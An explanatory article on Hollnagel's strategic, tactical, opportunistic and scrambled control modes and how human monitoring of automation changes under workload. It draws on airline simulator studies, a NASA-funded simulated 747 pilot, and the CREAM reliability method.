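# How people monitor automation as workload rises: strategic, tactical and opportunistic control

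## Monitoring, workload and Hollnagel's control modes

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Pilots do this while the autopilot flies, and control-room operators do it while computers run a refinery or a gas network. Most also answer calls, plan, keep records and talk to colleagues, which leaves them less time to watch the system.

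For example, an operator might be working the night shift at a water-treatment works where a computer runs the pumps and doses the chlorine. She has set the targets, and about every ten minutes she checks the tank levels, pump pressures and chlorine trend on her screens. Between checks she writes permits for a repair crew and prepares notes for the morning shift. At two o'clock the crew reports a stuck valve and a neighbouring site phones, and she doesn't check the chlorine trend again for 25 minutes.

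Her monitoring effort changed in those 25 minutes. Monitoring effort is how often, how long and how widely an operator checks the state of the automation and of what it controls. Here she checked less often. She could instead have kept looking every ten minutes but for only a few seconds, or checked only the tank levels. A study that counts only the frequency of checks would miss both of these changes.

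The calls and the permits are part of her taskload, the number and duration of the actions a situation demands, which an observer can measure. Workload is the demand on a person relative to that person's capacity, so it differs between people under the same taskload. Two calls and a permit may be easy for someone with twenty years at the works but take all of a newcomer's capacity. Experimenters can set taskload directly, but they have to infer workload, for instance from ratings that participants give afterwards. An experiment with more tasks therefore does not necessarily impose a higher workload.

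People in the field also disagree about how much an operator should monitor the automation. Designers traditionally planned control rooms for "operation by exception", where the engineer intervenes only when the alarm system calls for it. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues recount Zwaga and Hoonhout's 1994 objection that control-room engineers actively draw information out of the system and manage it by staying aware of its state. Monitoring is reactive when an operator checks the automation only in response to an alarm, a request or a visible problem. She may monitor this way because her employer designed the job that way, or because she seems to have no time for anything else. Hollnagel's model addresses the second case.

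### The contextual control model

Erik Hollnagel introduced the contextual control model (COCOM) in his 1993 book *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control*. In COCOM, a person chooses each next action based on how the situation appears at that moment. Hollnagel opposed procedural models, in which an operator follows a fixed series of steps from observing to diagnosing to acting. He argued that these models cannot account for how flexible and varied operators are, or for how the process keeps changing while they think. Operators' actions may still show regular patterns, but Hollnagel attributed these to the environment as much as to the person's goal.

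One of the model's three parts is competence, which is what the person is able to do. Stanton and colleagues explain that Hollnagel divided competence into two sets. The activity set holds the actions that the operator can carry out and that make sense in the present context, such as changing the dose, starting the standby pump or calling the chemist at the water works. The template set holds the plans, procedures, rules and rules of thumb that guide the choice among those actions.

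Constructs are what a person knows or assumes about the situation in which they act, according to *Modelagem da acao humana*, a set of Portuguese teaching slides that follow Hollnagel's 2000 restatement of the model. The slides note that other psychologists would call these mental models or schemas. For example, the operator's belief that the chlorine sensor is working is a construct. Constructs change through a cycle that Hollnagel took from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. The current understanding directs an action, the action and outside disturbances together produce events, and the events and feedback revise the understanding. Monitoring provides the feedback, so an operator who stops checking keeps acting without updating their understanding.

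Control, the remaining component, is how orderly a person's choice of the next action is. Hollnagel treated it as a continuum with four characteristic regions, the control modes. *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, by Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues, reproduces his original definitions.

In strategic control, a person looks far ahead, acts on higher-level goals and bases checks on what they expect to need. The operator at the water works knows demand will climb at six, so she looks at the reservoir at four, when there is still time to fill it. Hollnagel regarded this mode as the most efficient and robust, and the ideal to strive for.

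In tactical control, a person follows known rules and procedures. They still look beyond the needs of the moment, but not much further than the obvious consequences of the present situation. An operator who checks the screens every ten minutes because that is the routine is monitoring tactically.

In opportunistic control, the operator chooses the next action based only on the current context, and mainly on its most salient features, such as alarms, lights and noise. The operator falls back on habit and makes few checks, each prompted by an immediate need. Time pressure is a common cause of opportunistic control, but lack of knowledge can also lead to it. Stanton and colleagues mention a benign variety, explorative control, in which an operator faced with something unusual tries things out to see what happens.

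Scrambled control is the extreme mode, in which the choice of next action is unpredictable or random, as in panic. Stanton and colleagues give the example of a sudden, unfamiliar accident. According to Hollnagel, most errors occur in this mode.

Four parameters describe the control modes. The table follows *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026), which took its version from a 2005 book by Hollnagel and David Woods.

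| Control mode | Number of goals | Time that seems available | Evaluation of outcomes | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | From habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

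Of the four parameters, the time that seems available is mostly a cause of the mode, the way of choosing actions is close to a definition of it, and the evaluation of outcomes can be either. People with little time evaluate less, and so know less about how much time they have. Woltjer and colleagues, who used the scheme to classify airline crews, found the number of goals too hard to put into practice as a primary indicator and judged the mode from the other three parameters. That is a reasonable way to describe a crew, but a rater who uses apparent time pressure to classify a crew as opportunistic cannot then use that classification to show that time pressure makes crews opportunistic.

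### Time and the loop

Hollnagel made subjectively available time the main influence on the control mode. This subjective estimate depends on the actual time available, the speed of the process, the person's competence, the organisation's support and the quality of the displays. In later accounts of the model, he also compared subjectively available time with the time a person needs to evaluate the situation and the time needed to select an action.

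A made-up example shows how these work together. Suppose the operator notices the chlorine level rising and estimates that it will pass the legal limit in 12 minutes. She needs 5 minutes to work out the cause and 4 to choose a remedy, which leaves 3 to spare. Then a phone call takes 5 minutes. She now has 7 minutes for 9 minutes of thinking, so she will probably cut the evaluation short. She skips checking whether the sensor is faulty, assumes the dosing pump is at fault because it was last time, and resets it. She has moved from tactical towards opportunistic control, although she is as skilled and conscientious as before.

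If the reset fails, she has waited 3 minutes to find that out and has 4 left. She is no nearer the goal, choosing a remedy would use up all her remaining time, and she is tempted to try one switch after another. If the reset works, the trend reverses and she seems to have more time before the limit. She can then ask why the pump failed, which is tactical work again. Stanton and colleagues describe this loop for someone already in scrambled control: a wrong action shrinks the perceived time further and causes panic, while a right one brings the goal nearer, makes more time seem available and moves the person back up the continuum. The loop amplifies whatever happens first, so chance matters, because a lucky guess restores time just as a sound diagnosis does.

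The operator's perception of the time available can be wrong. If the sensor was faulty all along, she had the whole night but behaved as if she had 4 minutes. An operator can also mistake a fast-moving fault for a slow one, plan at leisure and run out of time. Feigh and colleagues think this happened in their experiment, where some participants seem to have done badly because they attempted more thorough methods than the time limit allowed. So the best mode is the one that fits the time actually available, which is not always the highest mode.

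People can also create more time for themselves. Woltjer and colleagues put crews in a Boeing 747 simulator through a missed approach, an autopilot failure and a bird strike that stopped one engine and damaged two others. Crews that raters placed in tactical or strategic control had generally got there by creating time, for example by not hurrying back to the runway. One crew instead turned towards the runway early and left itself too little time to deal with the engines, a shortage the researchers describe as self-created. Raters judged that its control of the engines ended up scrambled. So although the time available affects how much control a crew has, better control may also give the crew more time.

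Some researchers, including those who built a simulated airline pilot, use only strategic, tactical and opportunistic control. They may omit scrambled control because it is defined as choosing the next action at random. A simulated operator needs a rule for choosing its next action, and few modellers would want to attribute random choice to a trained professional in ordinary work. Such a rule would also give the modeller no information about when the operator looks at the automation. Leaving the mode out is harmless for questions about busy but manageable periods. It would be a mistake for emergencies, because some of the professional crews in the 747 simulator showed control that raters called scrambled or partly scrambled.

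### Several layers of control at once

COCOM describes one stream of actions, but the operator at the water works has several under way at once. Hollnagel later extended the model to cover this. The extended control model (ECOM) has four loops that run in parallel on different time scales, each with the same cycle of understanding, action and feedback. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, applies the model to car driving, where the loops are easy to recognise.

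Tracking keeps the car at its speed and in its lane. Corrections each last less than a second, and skilled drivers make them almost without attention. Regulating sets the targets for tracking, such as a new speed or a position relative to other cars. It takes from a second to a minute and needs attention when the manoeuvre is uncommon. Monitoring involves keeping track of the state of the car and driver relative to the road, including fuel, location, signs, traffic and hazards. It produces the plans that are carried out through regulating and tracking, and lasts from ten minutes to the whole trip. Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive. It takes a few minutes of concentrated work, mostly before the journey starts.

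At the water works, the computer is tracking when it holds the chlorine at a set level. Changing that level is regulating. Checking whether the whole works will get through the morning peak is monitoring, and deciding that a full reservoir matters more tonight than cheap electricity is targeting.

The ECOM layer called "monitoring" is narrower than monitoring effort. Reading a pressure gauge is one way to check on the automation, but when Woltjer and colleagues applied ECOM to the cockpit, they classed watching sensor values as tracking, and checking that values agree with the plan as regulating. They kept the monitoring layer for information that crews gather in order to plan, and renamed it "planning" for their second experiment to bring it closer to aviation terms. An operator who only compares numbers with limits, and no longer asks where they are heading, could therefore have stopped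 monitoring in the ECOM sense while still looking at her screens as often as before, and counting her glances would not detect the change.

ECOM also helps to explain why monitoring is exposed when work piles up. Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope of automation in the cars they were considering as high for tracking, medium for regulating, and low for monitoring and targeting. What automation leaves to the person is thus largely the upper half. A neglected tracking loop announces itself at once, since the car leaves its lane. A neglected monitoring loop may have no effect for half an hour, because the lower loops carry on towards the targets they last received, whether or not these still make sense. Checking the car's own condition, in their scheme, demands little attention and comes round intermittently but regularly, which is just the kind of task that a person can put off. (Watching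 traffic and hazards is different. It is continuous and demands a lot.)

Hollnagel and colleagues hold that a driver and car are in effective control only when they are in control at all four layers at once. A disturbance at one layer can affect the layers above or below it. Setting an earlier arrival time at the targeting layer may lead to riskier overtaking, and a skid may take so much attention that the driver loses track of the route.

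A second simulator experiment by Woltjer and colleagues, with Airbus A330 crews, shows what loss of the upper layers may look like. After an engine problem and a lightning strike, the crews had to choose an airport while a storm approached Amsterdam. In the first five minutes after deciding to break off the flight, crews that ended up landing at Amsterdam spent 48% of their activities on direct actions and the rest on planning. For crews that went to Brussels, the share of direct actions was 24%. Some of the Amsterdam crews had become absorbed in short-term matters such as the engines and the descent path, and discussed where to land only when they were already close. Experts rated the Brussels crews higher on anticipation, but this is not independent support because one of the six rating items was not landing at Amsterdam. The difference in how the crews spent their time does not depend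 on the ratings, but it comes from nine crews and does not establish whether their activities influenced the choice of airport or the reverse.

Here, "strategic" and "tactical" always refer to Hollnagel's control modes. In research on driving, they often refer to levels of the driving task, after a scheme John Michon proposed in 1985 in which planning the trip is strategic, manoeuvring is tactical, and steering and braking are operational. Michon's levels classify tasks by what they involve, whereas Hollnagel's modes classify behaviour by how the person chooses what to do. A driver who picks a new route in a panic is therefore working at Michon's strategic level under scrambled control, and one who moves over well ahead of a busy junction is carrying out a tactical manoeuvre under strategic control.

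### From more load to less monitoring

COCOM implies that monitoring should become reactive as taskload rises. More taskload uses up time and, for most people, raises workload. People feel they have less time left, so they look less far ahead, consider fewer goals, and move from strategic to tactical and then opportunistic control. Their checks change with the control mode. Strategic checks serve anticipated needs, tactical checks follow a routine, and opportunistic checks happen when something prompts them.

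The whole sequence can look right in a given workplace even if part of it is wrong, so it is better to treat it as four claims that need different evidence.

Feigh and colleagues have data on the claim that workload changes the control mode. They had noticed that airline managers who repair disrupted schedules weigh many alternatives on a quiet day, but on a very bad day may simply run the entire fleet an hour late. In the laboratory, they gave 16 students a small version of this job, with limits of 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes, and asked them to rate their control mode on a ten-point scale from scrambled to strategic. The time limit affected these ratings (p = 0.008). Participants rated themselves closer to scrambled with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18, though the trend was not a straight line. Felt time pressure, frustration and participants' views of their own performance helped predict the mode,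 but ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort did not.

That pattern fits Hollnagel's emphasis on time rather than effort. It also suggests that a general workload questionnaire may not show which mode people are in. However, the students had read Hollnagel's descriptions of the modes beforehand, so their ratings may partly reflect what they thought a person with 3 minutes ought to report. Two minutes into a final eight-minute run, the experimenters introduced an unexpected bomb threat and a diverted aircraft. Ten of the 16 students said they had changed mode, but they did not all change in the same direction, and the average self-rating did not change significantly.

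The claim that the control mode changes monitoring is a separate one, and the hardest to test cleanly. Elaborate evaluation of outcomes is one mark of strategic control, and checking on the automation is a large part of that evaluation, so the claim becomes true by definition if observers use the amount of checking to identify the mode. To test it properly, researchers have to identify the mode from something else, such as what people say about their plans, and then count the checks. The closest measure in the study by Feigh and colleagues is the use of extra information that was helpful but took time to fetch. Participants sought more of it when they had longer time limits (a correlation of 0.65), and the share they used helped to predict the mode they reported. However, fetching information such as a repair estimate is not the same as watching an automated process, and the experiment contained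 no automation to watch.

The claim that people drop monitoring before other work is about task shedding, which means dropping or postponing some tasks because there is no time for all of them. COCOM does not strictly imply that monitoring goes first and supports only a narrower claim. Under opportunistic control, people attend to whatever is most salient. A process running normally behind a screen is among the least salient things in the room, so a ringing telephone takes priority over it. Under tactical control, checking the screens is part of the routine, so there is no special reason to drop it before the permits, and training can protect it. If this is right, moderate load should reduce all the work roughly evenly, and monitoring should suffer disproportionately only once people pass into opportunistic control. An operator who has learned to leave the telephone ringing would be a counterexample,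 but the model can accommodate it because her template set contains a rule that others lack.

There is a strong general case for the last claim, that dropping monitoring does harm. Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund, in a paper in Johnson's (2002) *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, argued that recovery from a disturbance depends crucially on monitoring and on detecting deviations, which requires a clear idea of the state the system should be in. In a forest fire, that idea exists only in the heads of the people fighting it, but in a designed plant, engineers have built much of it into alarms, physical limits and procedures. Reactive monitoring may therefore work quite well at the water works for faults that the designers foresaw. It works badly for very unlikely events because, as the three researchers point out, the interface may have no provision for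 them.

The resulting harm also depends on the process. If an unnoticed dosing fault takes 40 minutes to do damage and 10 minutes to fix, checking every 25 minutes is enough, and the operator who let her ten-minute round slip to help the repair crew made a sensible trade. If the damage comes after 20 minutes, the same gap was dangerous, even if nothing failed that night. Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks automation less often than a stated standard requires and so misses failures. Whether an operator was complacent therefore depends on who set the standard and on what basis, which is disputed. Johansson and colleagues similarly object to studies of disasters that fault operators for decisions that only later events showed to be bad.

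Evidence linking control modes to results is limited. In the 747 experiment, Woltjer and colleagues compared the control modes of nine crews with the share of desirable actions that industry experts recorded for each crew, and crews in higher modes tended to score higher. On the second approach, the three crews that raters placed wholly or partly in strategic control all scored 75%, while a mostly scrambled crew scored 13%. The relation was weaker for handling the damaged engines, where an opportunistic crew scored 57%, the same as a tactical crew and a largely strategic one. The researchers ran no statistical test because they did not consider the two scales comparable. They had also picked the nine crews from the top and bottom of the expert scores, which makes any relation look clearer. Several of the experts' items for the approach were themselves planning actions, such as reviewing the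 aircraft's status and options, so a crew in strategic control would earn those points almost by definition. None of the scores separates monitoring from the crews' other actions, so a crew that planned well but monitored the automation poorly could, with luck, have scored near the top.

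## A simulated airline pilot in three control modes

Between 2006 and 2010, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a computer simulation for NASA in which a programmed pilot brings a Boeing 747-400 down to land at Los Angeles. They wanted to compare ways of dividing the work between pilot and automation while a cockpit is still being designed. The simulated pilot could fly in strategic, tactical or opportunistic control. Hollnagel's definitions of these modes don't specify which checks a pilot makes in each or exactly when, so the engineers had to decide both.

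Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* gives the full account of the project. Amy Pritchett, who led the project at first, later worked with So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh to describe the framework in *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) and the measures in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014). No human pilots took part in the experiment, so the results show what follows if pilots monitor as the team assumed, but are not evidence that they do.

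### The flight and who does what

Each flight starts at 31,000 feet, about 30 nautical miles before the top of descent, where the aircraft should start descending. From there it flies 95 miles to the runway, passing eleven waypoints. Published procedures set an altitude and a speed for each waypoint, such as 19,000 feet at the first, GRAMM, and 12,100 feet at the fourth, RIIVR. A controller clears the aircraft to lower altitudes step by step. The whole flight takes about 28 minutes.

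The flight management system is a computer that stores the route and calculates the target heading, altitude and speed. The autopilot and autothrottle then follow these targets. The pilot can program the computer through a keyboard unit, or bypass it and dial targets into a control panel. Johnson compared four ways of dividing the work.

| Division of work | Who receives the controller's instructions | Who manages the vertical path | Who manages the lateral path |
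|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Mostly automated | Pilot | Automation | Automation |
| Mixed | Pilot | Pilot | Automation |
| Mostly manual | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |

Even in the mostly manual division, the autopilot steers. In all four divisions, the pilot sets the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes and runs the checklists. The highly automated division was still a proposal, in which a data link would feed the controller's instructions directly into the computer.

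The simulation treats all this work as a list of actions, each with a priority, a duration and a time when it is next due. The program takes the action that is due soonest, assigns it to the pilot or the automation, then puts it back on the list with a new due time. The pilot can have only a limited number of actions in progress at once. When a new action would exceed the limit, the pilot delays or interrupts those with the lowest priority and returns to them when there is room. For example, if the controller calls while a pilot with a limit of three is dialling an altitude, extending the speed brakes and checking a waypoint, the waypoint check has to wait.

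The framework is meant to show how people manage many tasks in a working environment. *Simulating first-principles models of situated human performance* states that the framework is not intended to predict individual elements of human thinking within isolated tasks.

### What the pilot checks, and when

Johnson's three modes differ mainly in monitoring. In every mode the pilot still extends the flaps, answers the controller and runs the checklists. These 16 actions separate the modes:

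| Actions | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor altitude and descent airspeed | As required | Periodically | Anticipated |
| Monitor vertical deviation, distance to the waypoint, waypoint progress, heading trends and the "green arc" (which shows where the aircraft will reach its target altitude) | No | Periodically | Anticipated |
| Confirm changes of configuration, target altitude, target airspeed, the active waypoint and data messages | No | Periodically | Anticipated |
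| Verify the top of descent and the altitude restrictions ahead; slow down if the descent clearance is late; request a clearance | No | No | Anticipated |

The opportunistic pilot checks only altitude and airspeed, using them to tell when other tasks are due, such as extending the flaps. The tactical pilot makes these two checks and ten others in a regular round. The strategic pilot makes all twelve checks, adds four more actions, and times everything by what is coming next. The added actions include slowing down and requesting a clearance, which are not checks. If strategic pilots get better results, this may therefore be because they act early rather than because they check more.

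To anticipate, a programmed pilot needs a formula. For progress towards a waypoint, the rule is:

time until the next check = distance to the next waypoint / maximum airspeed

At an assumed maximum of 360 knots, the aircraft covers a tenth of a nautical mile per second. GRAMM is 30.7 miles beyond the top of descent, so a strategic pilot who checks at the top of descent looks again after 307 seconds. The nominal timetable allows about 350 seconds for this leg, so the aircraft still has 3.8 miles to go at that check. The pilot next looks after 38 seconds, with half a mile left, and then after another 5. These checks cluster just before the waypoint, where the route changes. A tactical pilot who checks every 60 seconds would look five times on the same leg, the last time 50 seconds before the waypoint. The strategic pilot therefore looks less often than the tactical one for the first five minutes.

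The rule is conservative because an aircraft flying below its maximum speed always gets its next check before it reaches the waypoint. At 180 knots, half the assumed maximum, each interval covers only half the remaining distance, so a five-mile leg near the runway brings checks after 50, 25, 13 and 6 seconds. (This holds in still air. The rule uses airspeed, and a strong tailwind can carry a fast aircraft over the ground more quickly than the rule allows for.)

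In flights with an unexpected tailwind, Johnson set the intervals directly for the mixed and mostly manual divisions, where the pilot manages the vertical path. The tactical pilot re-estimates the path every 60 seconds. The strategic pilot does so every 15 seconds, and every 2 seconds once the aircraft is more than 50 feet off the path. The opportunistic pilot corrects only the lateral path.

The longer a pilot waits between checks, the farther the aircraft can drift from its path. Between GRAMM and RIIVR, the planned path drops about 386 feet per mile. If the aircraft keeps its rate of descent, a 30-knot tailwind carries it an extra half mile each minute and leaves it 193 feet too high after 60 seconds. The strongest tailwind in the experiment, 80 knots, leaves it 515 feet too high in the same time. The team counted anything over 400 feet as a deviation, so the tactical pilot can start on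 the path and exceed that limit before the next check. In 15 seconds the 80-knot wind produces an error of 129 feet, and the strategic pilot switches to checking every 2 seconds.

### Responsibility without authority

Much of the monitoring exists only because the pilot is responsible for work the automation does. An agent has authority over a function when it has the resources to perform it, and responsibility when it is accountable for the outcome, legally and within the organisation. No supervision is needed when the pilot has both, but if the automation has the authority and the pilot keeps the responsibility, the pilot must check that the automation does the job properly. Johnson calls this division a mismatch between responsibility and authority.

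The pilot has more to check when automation handles more of a clearance. In the mostly manual division, the pilot hears the new altitude and dials it in. In the mostly automated division, the pilot hears it, programs it into the computer, and then confirms that the computer has the right target altitude and speed. In the highly automated division, the instruction goes directly to the computer, so the pilot must also confirm the data message. Similarly, a pilot who manages progress along the waypoints doesn't have to monitor it as a separate task. The highly automated division requires 14 of the 16 actions in the table, while the mostly manual division requires 9.

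*Modeling human-automation function allocation* notes that dividing up work creates more work, called teamwork, in coordinating the parts. Pritchett's slides on the project, *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck*, add that each new team member increases the total work, even if each member has less to do.

Johnson counted three mismatched functions in the highly automated division (the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication with the controller), two in the mostly automated division, one in the mixed division and none in the mostly manual division. He assumed that an autopilot certified to control heading, airspeed and vertical speed is responsible for these functions as well as authorised to perform them. That is debatable, since he also holds that pilots remain responsible for the safety of the flight. If the pilot were responsible for these three functions, every count would rise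 by three, so the order would stay the same but the mostly manual division would have three mismatches.

In the simulated flights, the two more automated divisions produced the most monitoring of this kind. The tactical and strategic pilots did the same amount. The opportunistic pilot did none, and so left unsupervised the functions that the automation performed but the pilot was responsible for. This follows from the definition of the mode, because the two checks that the opportunistic pilot keeps, altitude and airspeed, do not belong to mismatched functions.

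The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, illustrates the danger. The crew selected the wrong waypoint because two waypoints shared the same one-letter code. The computer had authority over the flight path and followed the selected route into mountains, while the pilots were still responsible for watching the terrain. Johnson treats the crash as a case of complacency, which he attributes either to competing tasks or to false trust in the automation. A crew that runs out of time needs a different remedy from one that trusts the computer too much, but he considers the division of work the underlying problem in both cases.

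### Taskload and the order of priorities

Johnson combined the four divisions of work and three modes with three limits on how many actions the pilot could have in progress: 3 (tight), 7 (moderate) and 50 (in effect unlimited). The aircraft flew ten times in each of these 36 combinations, for a total of 360 runs. Of each ten flights, one was nominal, three had a late clearance to descend, three had an unexpected change of route and three had an unexpected tailwind. Every action counted equally because the team had no data on how demanding each one was, so the experiment measured taskload rather than workload.

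Without an effective limit, the pilot averaged 543 actions per flight in the highly automated division, 544 in the mostly automated one, 773 in the mostly manual one and 902 in the mixed one. The mixed division was the busiest because the pilot had to operate the panel and also watch the computer's handling of the lateral path. In the two automated divisions, most actions were monitoring. Strategic pilots had the highest taskload because strategic control in this model consists largely of extra checks, although Hollnagel regarded it as the most efficient mode.

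Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the workload without reducing the total. His figures support the first claim better than the second. The highly automated division needed 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one, which he describes as "slightly lower". The difference was not statistically significant, but each average pools three control modes that differ greatly by design, and that much variation can hide a real difference. When he added up how long the actions took, the only significant difference was between the highly automated division (1,607 seconds) and the mixed one (2,396 seconds).

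Under the tight limit, strategic pilots monitored less in all four divisions, most of all in the automated ones. In the mixed and mostly manual divisions, they also did less of some other work. Tactical pilots missed more of their checks in the manual divisions than in the automated ones, presumably because they had more work there that took priority over checking. The moderate limit caused much less overload than the tight one.

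The team gave most monitoring actions a lower priority than other work. When the simulated pilot reaches its limit, the program delays the lowest-priority action, which is usually a check. The delayed checks are therefore not evidence that busy pilots stop monitoring. If the team had ranked checks above checklists, the same taskload would have delayed the checklists instead, and the simulated pilot would have kept monitoring while its other work piled up.

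The modes are also assumptions. The researchers chose a mode before each flight and the pilot kept it until the end, so a higher taskload could not move a strategic pilot into opportunistic control. The simulation therefore leaves out the first of the four claims that lead from more load to harm, that load changes the mode. The second claim, that the mode changes monitoring, is built into how the simulation defines the modes. The third, that monitoring is dropped before other work, is built into its order of priorities. The simulation calculates a result only for the fourth claim, that less monitoring does harm.

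A strategic pilot with a limit of three still plans all the checks but cannot carry them all out. An observer who counted only completed checks might judge this pilot to be tactical or opportunistic, although the pilot still chooses what to do in the same way. Anyone who studies real operators faces the same difficulty. The simulated pilot also always remembers a delayed or interrupted action and resumes it correctly. People sometimes forget, so the simulation may understate the harm of delaying a check.

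The unusual events did not raise overall taskload. Johnson had expected the change of route to overload pilots who had to reprogram the computer, but the extra work was small, and the direct route saved work by skipping waypoints. He also thought that the keyboard unit, which is made for planning ahead, suits strategic control, while the panel suits tactical control. He found no display that supports opportunistic control when managing the flight path, because the information the pilot needs is spread over several instruments. These are the modellers' own judgements, made while they programmed the modes. If they are right, a pilot in opportunistic control has to search for information when there is little time to do so.

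### Actions the pilot did not predict

Johnson measured how stable the work was by the percentage of actions the pilot had not predicted. Some of these actions were complete surprises, such as a new route. More often, the pilot knew an action might be needed but not when. The percentage was lowest in strategic control and highest in opportunistic control, and all three modes differed significantly (p < 0.0005). It also rose under the tight limit. Johnson suggests that strategic pilots manage the route better and so have less to redo when something happens.

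The way he calculated the percentage could produce the same pattern. Suppose a flight involves 40 unpredicted actions, whichever pilot flies it. They make up 10% of the total for an opportunistic pilot who performs 400 actions, but only 5% for a strategic pilot who performs 800. Pilots schedule most of their own checks and can predict them, so each additional check lowers the percentage. A tight limit reduces the number of checks, which raises the percentage again. The manual divisions, where the pilot performs more actions, also had lower percentages than the automated ones. Strategic pilots may have met fewer surprises, but we would need the raw counts to tell.

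### Missed altitude restrictions

The simulation calculates the aircraft's motion every twentieth of a second, so it can show whether the pilot's control mode affects the aircraft's path. The mode had no clear effect on the thrust used or the time taken to land. It had some effect on how many altitude restrictions the aircraft missed, but strategic control did not always do better.

In the late-descent flights, the aircraft reaches the top of descent at about 300 seconds, but the controller does not give the first clearance to descend until 430, 450 or 500 seconds into the flight. The aircraft has to lose 12,000 feet by the time it is due at GRAMM, at about 650 seconds. This requires a descent rate of about 2,060 feet per minute if it starts on time, and 4,800 if it starts at 500 seconds.

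Pilots who set their own vertical speed missed fewer restrictions in these flights. The flight management system keeps to a preset maximum rate of descent, and the team assumed the pilot does not notice this, so the aircraft came down too slowly in the two automated divisions. Across all four divisions, the number of missed restrictions did not differ significantly between modes (p = 0.086), but in the two automated divisions alone, strategic pilots missed significantly fewer (p < 0.0005).

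This advantage probably comes from the strategic pilot's habit of slowing down when the clearance is late, which the other pilots never do. How realistic the advantage is depends on how much the pilot slows down, and Johnson gives two figures for this. He gives 0.02 Mach, which he describes as within the allowed margin, when he defines the modes, but 0.2 Mach when he describes the scenario. At a cruising speed of Mach 0.85, slowing by 0.02 gains less than 5 seconds over 200 seconds of flight, while slowing by 0.2 gains 47 seconds. If the program used the larger figure, the simulated pilot gained most of that time by slowing down far more than a real pilot may without permission.

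In the tailwind flights, the automated divisions did better than the manual ones. The pilot's control mode made no difference in the automated divisions because the computer constantly adjusts its targets. In the mixed division, strategic pilots missed the fewest restrictions and opportunistic pilots the most, as the team had expected. But in the mostly manual division, strategic pilots did worst, even though they corrected the path every 15 seconds or less.

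Johnson tentatively suggests that the tailwind brings the aircraft to its cleared altitude early. The aircraft then levels off, and by the time the next clearance arrives, the next waypoint is too close. The simulated controller works from a fixed timetable, so closer monitoring cannot get the pilot permission to descend any sooner. However, the same thing happened in the mixed division, where strategic pilots did best, so this doesn't explain why the two divisions differed.

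These results don't show what happens when a busy pilot delays checks, because Johnson averages the missed restrictions over the three taskload limits. The most useful comparison would be between strategic pilots with limits of 3 and 50. Both have the same checks to make, so a difference in missed restrictions would come from the limit and the work it delayed.

### Where the summary and the statistics disagree

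Johnson ends his results by summarising how the control modes affected each measure. Some of these statements are stronger than his results support, and one contradicts them.

| Subject | Summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Automation outside the conditions it can handle | Less common in strategic control | No significant effect of mode on vertical deviations (p = 0.093) or on the time when the aircraft needed too steep a descent (p = 0.814) |
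| Monitoring created by mismatches | Only strategic control appeared to handle all of it | Tactical and strategic pilots did the same amount |
| Performance of the flight | Modes had an effect | No clear effect on thrust or landing time; an effect on missed restrictions in some divisions, once with strategic pilots worst |

The claim about automation matters most for monitoring because it suggests that a pilot who plans ahead keeps the automation within its limits. Johnson regards automation as outside these limits when it works as specified but still cannot meet its targets, for instance because a clearance came too late. The control mode had no significant effect on two of his three measures of this. For the third, the time the aircraft spent away from its commanded speed, he reports tests for the division of work and the scenario but none for the mode.

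A significant p-value would also mean less here than in an experiment with people, because every run uses the same programmed pilot. The runs differ in the wind or the controller's timetable, so a test can show that an effect is large compared with the differences between these scripted flights, but not that it would hold for other pilots.

The project's stated aim was to validate its measures, and Johnson considered them valid if they picked up problems already known from real cockpits. This is a weak test for overload and lost monitoring, because the team had programmed in the priorities that produce them. The measures can still help a designer see what a given set of assumptions implies. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* advises examining them together, since improving one may worsen another. Strategic control, for example, had the lowest percentage of unpredicted actions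 but the highest taskload. Johnson recommends comparing the results with those of people flying in simulators, and building a simulated pilot that can change modes in flight and forget what it was doing.

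## Gas-network teams whose control modes were coded minute by minute

Johnson's simulated pilot kept one control mode for a whole flight, but real people change modes. Hollnagel ordered the four modes from strategic through tactical and opportunistic to scrambled. In 1998 he used this order in the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which safety analysts use to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at an action.

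### From working conditions to error probabilities

CREAM has a basic version for quick screening and an extended version for closer analysis. In the basic version, the analyst infers the control mode from nine working conditions rather than from anything the operator does: the organisation, the physical surroundings, the displays and other support, the procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, the available time, the time of day, training and experience, and how well the crew works together. The analyst picks a level for each condition, and that level counts as improving reliability, reducing it or making no significant difference. Where conditions affect one another, the analyst applies rules to adjust some of the scores. The analyst then counts the improving and the reducing conditions and looks up the two totals on a chart with a region for each control mode.

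Each mode has a range for the probability that an action fails. In *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, Bedford and Bayley (2008) worked through all 31,104 combinations of levels to see how often each mode comes up.

| Control mode | Probability that an action fails | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 | 4% |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 | 52% |
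| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 | 37% |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1 | 7% |

Suppose a gas controller on a day shift has more goals than she can handle and never enough time. Both conditions count as reducing reliability. If the other seven conditions are ordinary, her score is two reducing and none improving. If that score falls in the chart's opportunistic region, the analyst gives each of her actions a 1% to 50% chance of failure. If it falls in the tactical region, the range is 0.1% to 10%. Moving from the tactical to the opportunistic region therefore multiplies the lower limit by ten and the upper limit by five.

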